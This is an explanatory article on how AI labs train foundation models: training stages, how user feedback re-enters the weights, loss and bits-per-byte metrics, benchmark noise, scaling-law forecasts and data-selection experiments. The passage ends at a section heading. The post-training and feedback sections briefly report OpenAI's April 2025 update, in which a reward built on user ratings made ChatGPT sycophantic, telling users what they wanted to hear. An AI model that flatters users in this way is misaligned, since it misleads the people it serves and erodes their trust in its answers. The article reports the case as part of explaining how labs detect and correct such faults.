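# How AI labs use evaluations and product feedback to train foundation models

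## How a frontier model is made, and where feedback can enter

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains on a very broad body of data and then adapts to many uses, such as answering questions, writing software and searching documents. The most capable ones, called frontier models, come from a small group of companies, among them OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini).

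Researchers at these companies measure a model directly, by how well it predicts text and how it scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Product teams look at how people use the model, including which answers they rate badly, which edits they keep, and whether they come back. Either kind of evidence improves the model only when someone uses it to change the weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output. Developers set the weights in a sequence of stages, and they can use user feedback much more easily in some stages than in others.

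Commercial labs describe this sequence only in fragments. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives a much fuller account of six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The team also released its training data, code and logs. Its largest model, with 375 billion weights, gives a sense of the relative sizes of the stages.

### Pretraining

Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and its command of language. Developers collect an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program compares that forecast with the token that actually follows. The penalty for one forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The average penalty over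 N tokens is the loss:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token | the tokens before it)

If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69; if the probability was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Training repeatedly nudges all the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss.

For the largest K2-Horizon model, each nudge (a "step") used about 34 million tokens, and the run took 450,000 steps, or 15.1 trillion tokens. The training data included web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. Much of it was synthetic, meaning that other models had generated it. The team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for the model family. The system saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights, about every 250 steps. Checkpoints let engineers return to an earlier state when a run goes wrong, and they let researchers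 test the model before the run ends. *K2-Horizon* describes keeping one roughly every 5,000 steps for such tests.

Pretraining consumes most of the computing power, so a lab can't run it several times and pick the best result. The K2 Team settled the main choices beforehand with small experiments, relying on scaling laws, which are rules for predicting a large model's behaviour from smaller ones. It still changed the data mix once during the run, after 210,000 steps. The resulting model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions in the same style, because the web has many lists of questions.

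### Mid-training

The next stage, mid-training, is shorter and uses the same objective as pretraining, with more carefully selected data. The term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, according to *OctoThinker* (2025), a study of how this stage prepares models for later training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that no standard definition exists and offers a working one, which is any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually smaller than the first and larger than the second. In *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) emphasise its purpose, which is to strengthen chosen abilities such as mathematics, coding and handling long documents while keeping general abilities intact.

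The K2 model's mid-training used about 1.9 trillion tokens, an eighth as many as its pretraining. In three steps, the team increased the amount of text the model could handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about half a million. It also added records of AI agents carrying out tasks by calling tools one after another, material that developers used to save for the final stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI similarly placed instructions and worked-out reasoning in the earlier stages of its open model's training to prepare for the last one. Mid-training produces the base model, the starting point for anything customers will see.

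### Post-training

Post-training turns the base model into one that answers, follows instructions and declines certain requests. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after a bad update to ChatGPT in April 2025, describes the company's procedure unusually clearly. OpenAI first uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on good responses written by people or existing models, and then reinforcement learning.

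In reinforcement learning, the model receives a prompt and writes an answer. A scoring procedure gives the answer a number, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new prompts. Nobody has to write an ideal answer as long as there is a way to score the model's answers. A program can score tasks with checkable results, such as code that must pass a test. When quality is more a matter of judgement, labs often use a reward model, a second model they have trained to predict which answers people prefer.

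Training usually combines several rewards. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behaviour and whether users like the answer, and says that how much each one counts affects the result. This gives the lab a lot of influence over the product for comparatively little computing. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialist versions of its largest model, merged them into one, and fine-tuned the result on about 330 billion tokens, roughly 2% of the number used in pretraining. All of this took 13.3 days of running time.

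### Deployment

A finished candidate model still has to pass review. In the process OpenAI described in 2025, staff first ran offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of tasks without live users. Experts then tried the model, and other tests checked its safety. The last step was a small A/B test, in which a few randomly chosen users get the new version, everyone else keeps the old one, and the lab compares the two groups' ratings and behaviour.

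After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed until the next version. They do not change during a conversation, even if the product stores notes about the user. To improve the model, the lab has to apply what it learns from use in one of the earlier stages or in the decisions around them.

### Five ways back in

Feedback can enter a model most directly through its training text, when a lab keeps users' conversations and trains a later model on them. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced this for consumer accounts whose owners allow it, including their coding sessions, but excluded business customers and developers who use Claude through its API. OpenAI may train on interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, subject to users' settings, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Google's *Public Summary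 of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists chats with its Gemini apps as training content.

This route is slow. Anthropic extended its storage of such data from 30 days to five years. Its reason, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*, was that models released at that time had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier. Text can be added after development begins, so the delay can be shorter. A rough lower bound is the time from a model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has little or no information about the world, to its release. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and the model was released on 3 September, about four months later. For Gemini 3 Pro the gap was ten months. So a conversation added to the training text of a new base model probably takes between several months and two years to affect anyone.

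User feedback may also reach a new model less visibly, through text generated by older models. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate synthetic training data for GPT-6 Astra. If users' ratings shaped how those older models write, training on their text could pass some of that influence to GPT-6 Astra. This is an inference, and OpenAI has published nothing that would confirm it or rule it out.

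User requests can also supply the prompts for post-training. The lab may discard the original answers and use only the requests, so that the model practises on realistic tasks instead of invented ones. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" as part of the training corpus. It separately permits training on chats when a user presses a feedback button or otherwise agrees, and on data from employees' use of unreleased models. It does not specify whether the prompts come from those chats.

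New prompts can take effect with the next round of post-training, which means weeks or a few months. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks, and each involved new post-training. Google has lately moved faster. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index has entries for Gemini 3.6 Flash (21 July 2026), 3.7 Flash (13 August) and 3.8 Flash (2 September). These dates show how often a change could reach users, but not how old the feedback behind it was, or whether there was any.

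Feedback can also enter more directly, through the reward. In the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, so users' approval helped determine which answers became more likely. The delay is again usually one post-training cycle, but it can be far shorter. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns users' reactions to its Composer model into rewards and can release a new checkpoint about every five hours (Jackson, Trapani et al., *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). This is the fastest documented loop, and it works partly because programmers usually react to a suggested edit within an hour.

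Product use can also change the evaluations. When customers run into a fault that no existing test covers, the lab can write a test that every later candidate has to pass. This can affect the weights even if no user's words enter the training data, because the test influences which checkpoints, data and methods the lab keeps. The lab may write the test quickly, but it has no effect on the model until the next version. According to AI Engineer's account of a 2025 conference talk, users liked the speed of Cursor's early prototypes but did not find them capable enough for daily work, so the company built an internal benchmark from its own repositories and development work. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in its release process before April 2025, but was adding one within a week of withdrawing the update.

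Finally, the way people use models affects what labs choose to build. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier, and said this would become a larger part of its safety work. For GPT-6 Astra, it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. A small feature may take weeks to build, while an ability that requires a new base model takes as long as that model does, often most of a year or more.

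### Why the base model changes slowly

Most documented product feedback changes post-training. It reaches pretraining more slowly and less directly. Google's releases show the difference in pace. Gemini 3 Pro was released in November 2025 with knowledge up to January 2025, and Google states that every later model in the family builds on it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) describes a model that came out nine months and several releases later. That model's official cutoff was March 2026, but its knowledge of some subjects still stopped at January 2025. Google had apparently trained further on newer text without replacing the underlying model.

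Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's users can influence the training that Cursor adds, but not the original pretraining, which Moonshot had already finished.

Evaluations are probably the most likely way for product feedback to influence pretraining. The Allen Institute built a set of benchmarks to guide decisions about the Olmo 3 base model, and the K2 Team used evaluation findings in later data and training stages. If a commercial lab adds a test based on a user complaint to a set like that, the complaint can influence pretraining without any transcript entering the corpus. Something similar may already happen at OpenAI, which attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of its pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. OpenAI does not say whether evidence from users prompted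 any of these changes.

The documents are a poor sample of how labs train models. OpenAI explained its post-training in detail because an update had failed in public, and no similar failure has made a lab explain its pretraining. Labs may well use large quantities of chats in pretraining. Since August 2026 the European Union has been enforcing a rule that developers publish summaries of their training data, but for user data, the official form only requires them to state whether they used it and which products it came from. The form has no field for the training stage or the amount.

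The answers on those forms also give little detail. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, grades the summaries from A+ to F for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5's got C and D+, and Gemini 3 Pro's got C+ and C. The project found no summary for another 46 models that seemed to need one.

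Voluntary disclosure has been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Several criteria were also stricter than in 2024, so the drop overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Google scored zero on disclosing the five largest sources of product usage data that went into training, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the index's score sheet for the company. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organisations and found only moderate progress on sharing what users tell them, even among the leaders.

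## Measuring a pretraining run while it is under way

A pretraining run takes weeks or months and costs too much to repeat, so the team needs to find out early whether the model is learning as well as it should. There is no user feedback yet because there is no product. The team instead uses the loss and saved checkpoints to check that nothing has gone wrong and to forecast how good the finished model will be.

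### Loss and bits per byte

The training loss is an average over all the tokens in the current step, about 34 million in the K2-Horizon run, so it varies little by chance. It can still mislead, because the model can lower its loss by memorising text that repeats. The loss also depends on the mix of text. Code is usually easier to predict than prose, so a mix with more code lowers the loss immediately, before the model has improved.

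Teams therefore also compute the loss on text held out of the training data. They use the same formula, keep the weights fixed during the test, and calculate a separate figure for each domain, such as web pages, mathematics or code. A single average would hide trade-offs, such as when a model improves on code but gets worse at French. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.0 is a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

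Loss per token stops being comparable when two models cut text into tokens differently. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of open models, describes a new tokenizer (the program that does the cutting) that fitted an average of 3.94 characters of English into a token, up from 3.17. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the loss per token goes up even if the model predicts the text equally well. Bits per byte corrects for this by spreading the penalty over bytes, the units in which computers store text:

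bits per byte = −Σ log p(correct token | the tokens before it) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts natural logarithms into bits. Plain English takes one byte per character. If two models both had a loss of 2.0 per token, the one with the older tokenizer would score 0.91 bits per byte and the one with the newer tokenizer 0.73, so the second would predict the text much better. Bits per byte is also a compression rate, since a program could in principle use the model's predictions to store each byte of text in about that many bits on average.

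Held-out text should be absent from the training data, because a model that has already seen the test text can score well on it without being good at predicting new text. Most public writing is hard to exclude because copies are scattered across the web. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used the loss on a dataset derived from the company's internal codebase, which was large and absent from the training set. Two years later, in a video about training GPT-4.5, OpenAI staff said the codebase was still their best held-out set. They joked that a model "is its monorepo loss", where a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code. These remarks appear in *GPT 4.5*, a page of transcribed excerpts with comments.

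In the same conversation, the team stressed that the results of scaling experiments depend heavily on the metric, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the video. That caution applies to the codebase too, because a company's code is much more like what programmers ask of a model than like a request for advice about a divorce. The team's account is still good evidence of what one lab trusts.

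Teams also watch the loss curve for signs of faults. During GPT-4.5's run, the team spent "a lot of" time "watching loss curves", and about half of the signs that looked really bad were harmless. One speaker compared judging the noisier signals to "reading tea leaves". One real fault caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps, so it would have been easy to dismiss. The cause was a bug in a simple summation routine in PyTorch, the open-source library the training code used. It had received the fewest votes when the team voted on possible causes. Fixing it cleared up several problems that had seemed unrelated.

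### Why benchmark scores jump about

Loss changes smoothly because it averages a continuous value over a huge number of tokens. If the probability of a correct token rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the loss falls slightly. A benchmark usually has a few hundred or a few thousand questions, each marked right or wrong. When the model gives two answers nearly equal probability, a tiny change in the weights can flip the mark, and the next checkpoint may flip it back.

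All-or-nothing scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a problem takes ten correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. At 0.80 per token it solves the problem 11% of the time, and at 0.95 it solves it 60% of the time, while the loss on those tokens falls gradually from 0.22 to 0.05. Some of what researchers call emergence, the abrupt appearance of an ability as models grow, comes from this kind of scoring. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) points out that changing the metric removes some of the jumps but not all of them.

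How large is the noise? Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured it on 30 benchmarks at the Allen Institute for AI, using these definitions:

noise = standard deviation of the scores at the last n checkpoints / their mean

signal = (highest score − lowest score among comparable models) / their mean

For models with a billion weights, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints of training, so a one-point difference between two of these checkpoints means very little. Researchers also trained ten copies of a model from different random starting weights and ten more with the data in a different order. The benchmarks that were noisy across these copies were mostly also noisy across late checkpoints (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A lab can therefore estimate the noise from the late checkpoints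 of the run it already has.

One way to get a steadier reading is to average the scores of several neighbouring checkpoints. Another is to drop bad questions. A set of 16 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, separated models more reliably than the whole test did. Ten of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratio of signal to noise.

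Replacing the right-or-wrong mark with bits per byte on the benchmark's correct answers raised the signal-to-noise ratio the most. The ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. Bits per byte is especially useful for small models and early checkpoints, which may solve none of the problems but still assign more and more probability to the correct answers. However, it measures something slightly different from whether a model can solve the problems, because a model can solve one differently from the reference answer, or assign high probability to the reference answer without being able to produce a correct answer itself.

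### Forecasting the finished model

Small experiments can show what loss the big run ought to reach. The usual scaling law is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−a)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. E is a floor, the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of the text itself and that no model can remove. A sets the size of the removable part, and a sets how quickly it shrinks. Researchers train a series of small models, fit the three constants to their final losses, and then put in the C of the planned run. If the real run ends up well above the forecast, they have a reason to look for a fault.

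The exponents in these scaling laws are small. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, works through those Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. Doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss would have taken roughly 10,000 times as many weights. The laws were influential because they held over many orders of magnitude, which a lab needs to plan an expensive run from cheap ones.

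Including the floor also affects the accuracy of predictions. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested formulas with and without it on Pythia, a family of open research models. The version without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the model with 12 billion weights. Adding the floor as a third constant cut the error on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, from 22% to 6% for the standard Pythia models and from 22% to 10% for those trained on de-duplicated text.

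A loss forecast is of limited use for planning a product because it doesn't show what the model can do. The second step therefore uses an S-shaped curve to convert loss into a benchmark score. At high loss, the score is at the level of guessing. As loss falls, the score climbs steeply, then flattens near the top.

The following figures are invented. Suppose small runs give

L = 1.80 + 0.60 × (C/10^21)^(−0.15)

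and suppose that on a four-choice test, where guessing earns 25%,

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(20 × (L − 2.0)))

| Training operations | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.40 | 25% |
| 10^23 | 2.10 | 34% |
| 10^25 | 1.95 | 80% |

The first hundredfold increase in computing lowers the loss by 0.30 and raises the score by only nine points, while the second lowers the loss by half as much and raises the score by 46 points. The score rises faster the second time because the model has reached the steep part of the curve relating score to loss, not because anything odd has happened to the model.

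Forecasts are also most sensitive to small errors on the steep part. If the true exponent were 0.13 instead of 0.15, the loss at 10^25 operations would be 1.98 and the accuracy would be 69%. If it were 0.17, the loss would be only slightly lower, at 1.93, but the accuracy would be 86%. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that, in general, uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast's range with the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs, and that estimating the floor as well adds more uncertainty.

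### The GPT-4 and Llama 3 forecasts

The best-known successful forecast of a model's final loss was for GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI fitted a scaling law, including a term for the minimum achievable loss, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI used this law to predict the model's final loss on the company's internal codebase. The actual loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI said it chose loss because other measures tended to be noisier across different amounts of compute.

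OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of small Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing. It used the average logarithm of the pass rate, which followed a power law more closely than the ordinary pass rate. The method requires every model to solve every problem at least once in a large number of attempts, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. Most were accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

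OpenAI acknowledged limits to predicting performance from smaller models. Performance on a single problem can get worse as models grow. On the Hindsight Neglect task, larger models scored lower until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have given a wrong prediction.

Meta forecast Llama 3's benchmark performance in the two steps described above. Its researchers trained pilot models with 40 million to 16 billion weights, using up to 10^22 operations each. They first related the amount of training computation to the probability that a model assigns to the correct answers in a benchmark, and then related that probability to accuracy. The flagship model used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 3,800 times as many as the largest pilot runs, and the forecast only slightly underestimated its score on ARC Challenge. Meta also used the pilot runs to help choose the flagship's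 size. Extrapolating from them gave 402 billion weights, and Meta built a model with 405 billion.

This test was somewhat easier than it sounds. For the second step, Meta also used its older Llama 2 models, which had more training than the pilot runs and so provided data for the higher-accuracy part of the S-curve. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* plots the forecast for only one benchmark, ARC Challenge.

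### How later tests turned out

Outside researchers found that loss predicts scores less reliably across many tasks than across a chosen few. Lourie and colleagues reexamined existing results on 46 tasks and found that scores followed a simple function of loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

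The choice of held-out text could reverse a comparison between two sets of training text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, one set looked better when researchers measured the loss on web pages, and the other looked better when they measured it on programming code. But some of the irregularity came from the experiments. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell as scale increased in one group's models but followed a smooth curve in another's. Scores on a yes-or-no reading test seemed to have no trend until researchers included models with a wider range of losses.

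Apple's researchers got better results by dropping the intermediate step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models with up to 17 billion weights and fitted accuracy directly to computing:

−log Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores zero. They fitted the law on the smaller runs and used it to predict the results of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average relative error was about 2%, against 6% to 7% for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the difference to errors in the loss forecast, which grow when they pass through the second curve, as in the invented example above. The direct law still missed by 13% on one set of programming problems, and it holds only for a fixed data mix and once a model scores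 clearly above chance. Extrapolating by a factor of 6.7 is also much easier than extrapolating by Meta's factor of 3,800.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used smaller Pythia models to forecast how often the largest would solve mathematics problems. Forecasts based on training compute became reliable once the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. Without models that large, the errors grew and the fitted constants were unstable. OpenAI's forecast extrapolated across a factor of 1,000. It may have worked partly because the company had spent years making its training behave predictably, and partly because the forecast left out the hardest problems, where small models' results are almost uninformative.

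Schaeffer and colleagues also tried forecasting from the probability that a model gives to a reference solution. The relation between that probability and the pass rate was stable over about five orders of magnitude of compute, but the forecasts were no more accurate overall. The relation is still useful during a live run because each checkpoint gives a new measurement of the probability.

Noise across checkpoints limits any forecast. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict the benchmark scores of OLMo 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion weights. Benchmarks with more noise in the last 30 checkpoints tended to have larger forecast errors (a correlation of 0.65). The relative error was 39% on GSM8K accuracy and 24% on MBPP. When they instead forecast bits per byte on the correct answers, these errors fell to 6% and 1%, and the error fell on 73% of all benchmarks. But on SQuAD,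 a reading-comprehension test, it rose from 8% to 28%.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute many failed forecasts from very small models to careless tuning. They varied training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, models of 4 to 34 million weights showed no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Smaller models are more sensitive to these settings. In a random search, 8% of combinations came close to the best result at 4 million weights, compared with 28% at 134 million. Even so, the researchers advise against extrapolating losses far beyond the measured range, because small errors compound.

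The same work relies on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they are pretrained on the same data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) supports this for small models. Scores on each task followed a single curve against held-out bits per byte for models with 14 to 600 million weights, whether the runs repeated the training text or added paraphrases of it. Together with the reversals that Lourie, Hu and Cho found between different training sets, this suggests that loss is a good guide to a model's progress within one run but a poor one for comparing models trained on different data (see the next section). When a lab changes the data mix halfway through a run, as the K2 Team did, the old curve from loss to accuracy may no longer apply.

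Other papers try to get more information from the small models. Averaging the token losses discards most of the information in them, so *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives all the individual losses to a neural network that forecasts task scores. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were 44% better on average than those from S-shaped curves. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with benchmarks on which small models score zero. It gives the models hints at eleven levels of completeness, fits a single scaling law to compute and hint completeness, and uses that law to forecast scores without hints. Both approaches are promising, but neither paper gives evidence that a frontier lab uses its method.

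Forecasts of loss have held up well at the largest scale anyone has described. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in February 2025 that GPT-4.5 was the point at "that next order of magnitude" on the scaling trend. But a scaling law does not include the cost of serving the model. *GPT 4.5* reports that the model went on sale at 15 times GPT-4o's price for input and 10 times its price for output, and concludes that its advantages did not justify the expense.

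### Testing reasoning in a base model

Pretraining checkpoints are hard to evaluate because a model trained only to continue text may follow a question with something other than an answer. Labs usually address this with a few-shot prompt, which puts several solved examples before the real question so that the most natural continuation is another answer. OpenAI used five examples to test base GPT-4 on MMLU. It also used five on GSM8K, with the working written out so that the model would reason before answering.

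*No Second Run* (2026) reports that its base model got different results on the same benchmark under different test procedures, so its researchers take the best result from several procedures. This makes sense for a base model, because a low score may only mean that the prompt was unsuitable. However, the best of several noisy scores will tend to be too high.

A second method scores a set of possible answers instead of having the model generate one. The tester adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each answer, then either counts how often the correct answer scores highest or reports its bits per byte. This takes little compute and works on weak models. It reveals less about reasoning, because a model can assign the highest probability to the right final answer without being able to produce the steps that lead to it.

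To test that, researchers let the model try each problem many times. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts and s of them are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose k attempts from the n − s failures) / (number of ways to choose k attempts from all n)

With 10 attempts and 2 successes, pass@1 is 20%, while pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@k can solve the problem but rarely does. This matters for reinforcement learning because, when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, the model has to produce a correct answer occasionally or there is nothing to reinforce. Measuring pass@k requires a lot of sampling, so Schaeffer and colleagues limited the computation by using only 128 problems from each of two benchmarks.

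The most direct way to test a checkpoint is to give it a short round of post-training and evaluate the result. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) compares this with testing the base model without post-training. The researchers had four base models try to fix real software faults, then fine-tuned each on the same 70,000 examples and tested them again on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of such repairs. The four models ranked in the same order both times. This would happen by chance one time in 24, and the researchers call it only a consistency check.

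### From base-model scores to reinforcement learning

In 2023, the training that followed pretraining affected results on this kind of test less than it does now. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tried, GPT-4 did about as well before reinforcement learning as after it. Labs now use reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, so a checkpoint that looks better during pretraining may not be better when all training is finished.

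Pass@k seems to be a reasonable guide to how well a checkpoint will do after reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points of a pretraining run and found that, on mathematics problems, those with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a single law that predicts the whole course of reinforcement learning from a model's size and its amount of pretraining. The researchers tested the law by leaving out all runs of one size and predicting them from the others. These predictions came close, as did those for two further sizes, 32 and 410 million weights. But the largest model in the fit had 680 million weights, and the researchers expect predictions for larger models to have at least as much error as they saw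 at that size.

A base model's ability to judge answers may also help predict how well it will perform after post-training. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) scores base models on how well they tell better responses from worse ones. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models then went through 200 steps of reinforcement learning on medical questions. Their final ranking broadly matched the earlier scores, which had correctly predicted that a newer model with 4 billion weights would beat an older one with 7 billion. The result is encouraging, but it covers only three models.

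*No Second Run*, which compared checkpoints from a single pretraining run, conflicts with these results. The checkpoint at step 159,000 ranked first in its group as a base model but third after fine-tuning, while the one at step 210,000 rose from sixth to first. Checkpoints from one run are probably much closer in ability than four separately built models, so their ranking changes more easily. Some of the changes may be the kind of noise that Heineman and colleagues measured.

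*No Second Run* offers another explanation, which it calls learning aptitude. For most of its models, the score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of post-training data, but the slopes differed. In an invented example, model A scores 50 after 1,000 examples and gains 4 points for every tenfold increase, while model B starts at 46 and gains 8. They are level after 10,000 examples, and B leads by 4 points after 100,000, so a lab that chose between them on the first score would have picked the wrong one. Measuring the slope takes at least two trial rounds of fine-tuning per checkpoint, which still use little compute compared with pretraining.

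*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) warns that models that score well after supervised fine-tuning can do worse than expected after reinforcement learning. In one of its experiments, the choice of fine-tuning data made little difference to how Qwen3 models performed after reinforcement learning. A team may therefore have to run some reinforcement learning on a checkpoint to find out how it will respond.

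## Choosing training data by experiment

When evaluations or repeated user complaints expose a weakness in a base model, developers usually change the training data for the next one. They find or generate text that might help, train small models with and without it, and add it to the next model's training mixture if the scores improve. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) describes such experiments as routine at frontier companies. The most detailed accounts are of open models, especially the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.

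*Olmo 3* describes testing a dataset before adding it to the training mixture. The team wanted the model to handle a wider range of subjects and question styles in multiple-choice tests, so it had GPT-4o mini rewrite posts and comments from academic discussion groups on Reddit as multiple-choice questions in seven formats. It then trained one copy of a pretrained checkpoint on 10 billion more tokens, half of them from these questions, and another on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The questions raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, from 22.4 to 21.2. The team still made the questions 5.9% of the mid-training mixture, which also contained a lot of mathematics.

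### Comparing small models on rival datasets

The simplest experiment is to train one small model on each candidate dataset, keeping model size, number of tokens and training settings the same. The team then assumes that the dataset that produces the best small model will also produce the best large one. Checking that assumption would require training the large model on every dataset, which nobody can afford at the frontier.

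In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested whether small models can be used to predict which dataset will produce the better billion-weight model. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes up to a billion weights and with three random seeds each, and compared every pair of datasets. The dataset that did better at 150 million weights also did better at a billion in about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Eight methods that used scaling laws to extrapolate from several sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of computing.

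The success rate varied widely by test. On an easy set of school science questions, experiments with tiny models identified the right dataset, while on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even experiments with fairly large models did little better than guessing. Two programming tests went from useless to about 80% reliable when the researchers scored small models by the probability they gave to the correct answer instead of by whether they got it right. Two mathematics tests stayed close to chance with either scoring method. This is a problem because labs most want to improve mathematics and code. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) also warns that very small experiments become inaccurate on both, because the models have had too little training.

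The 80% figure is also for going from models with 150 million weights to models with one billion. The largest K2-Horizon model is hundreds of times bigger than the one-billion-weight models, and no comparable test exists at that size.

Training settings can change the winner too. Wang and colleagues compared a public web dataset with a version from which more duplicates had gone. At one learning rate the original was better, and at a slightly higher one the stricter version was. They explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

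change in test loss ≈ −η × (alignment) + ½ × η² × (curvature)

Here η is the learning rate, alignment measures how far the dataset pushes the weights in a direction that lowers the test loss, and curvature measures how quickly that benefit shrinks as the step gets longer. In an invented example, dataset A has alignment 1.0 and curvature 10, and dataset B has alignment 0.8 and curvature 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss more, by 0.0095 compared with 0.0079 for B. At 0.1, B lowers it more, by 0.07 compared with 0.05 for A.

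To fix this, they train the small models with a very low learning rate, so that alignment determines the result. They ranked 23 datasets this way with a 125-million-weight model and compared the ranking with one from a billion-weight model whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, rose above 0.95.

Some data choices depend on scale, and a better small-scale experiment won't fix that. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million weights did better when trained on Wikipedia-derived text 36 times rather than 24, but 24 was clearly better for a model with 80 million weights. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from Apple, found that small training runs did best on the top 3% of web text, and that the best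 share grew to about 30% with a thousand times the compute. A lab that copied its small-scale settings to a large run would therefore repeat text too many times and discard too much.

### Fitting a formula for the mixture

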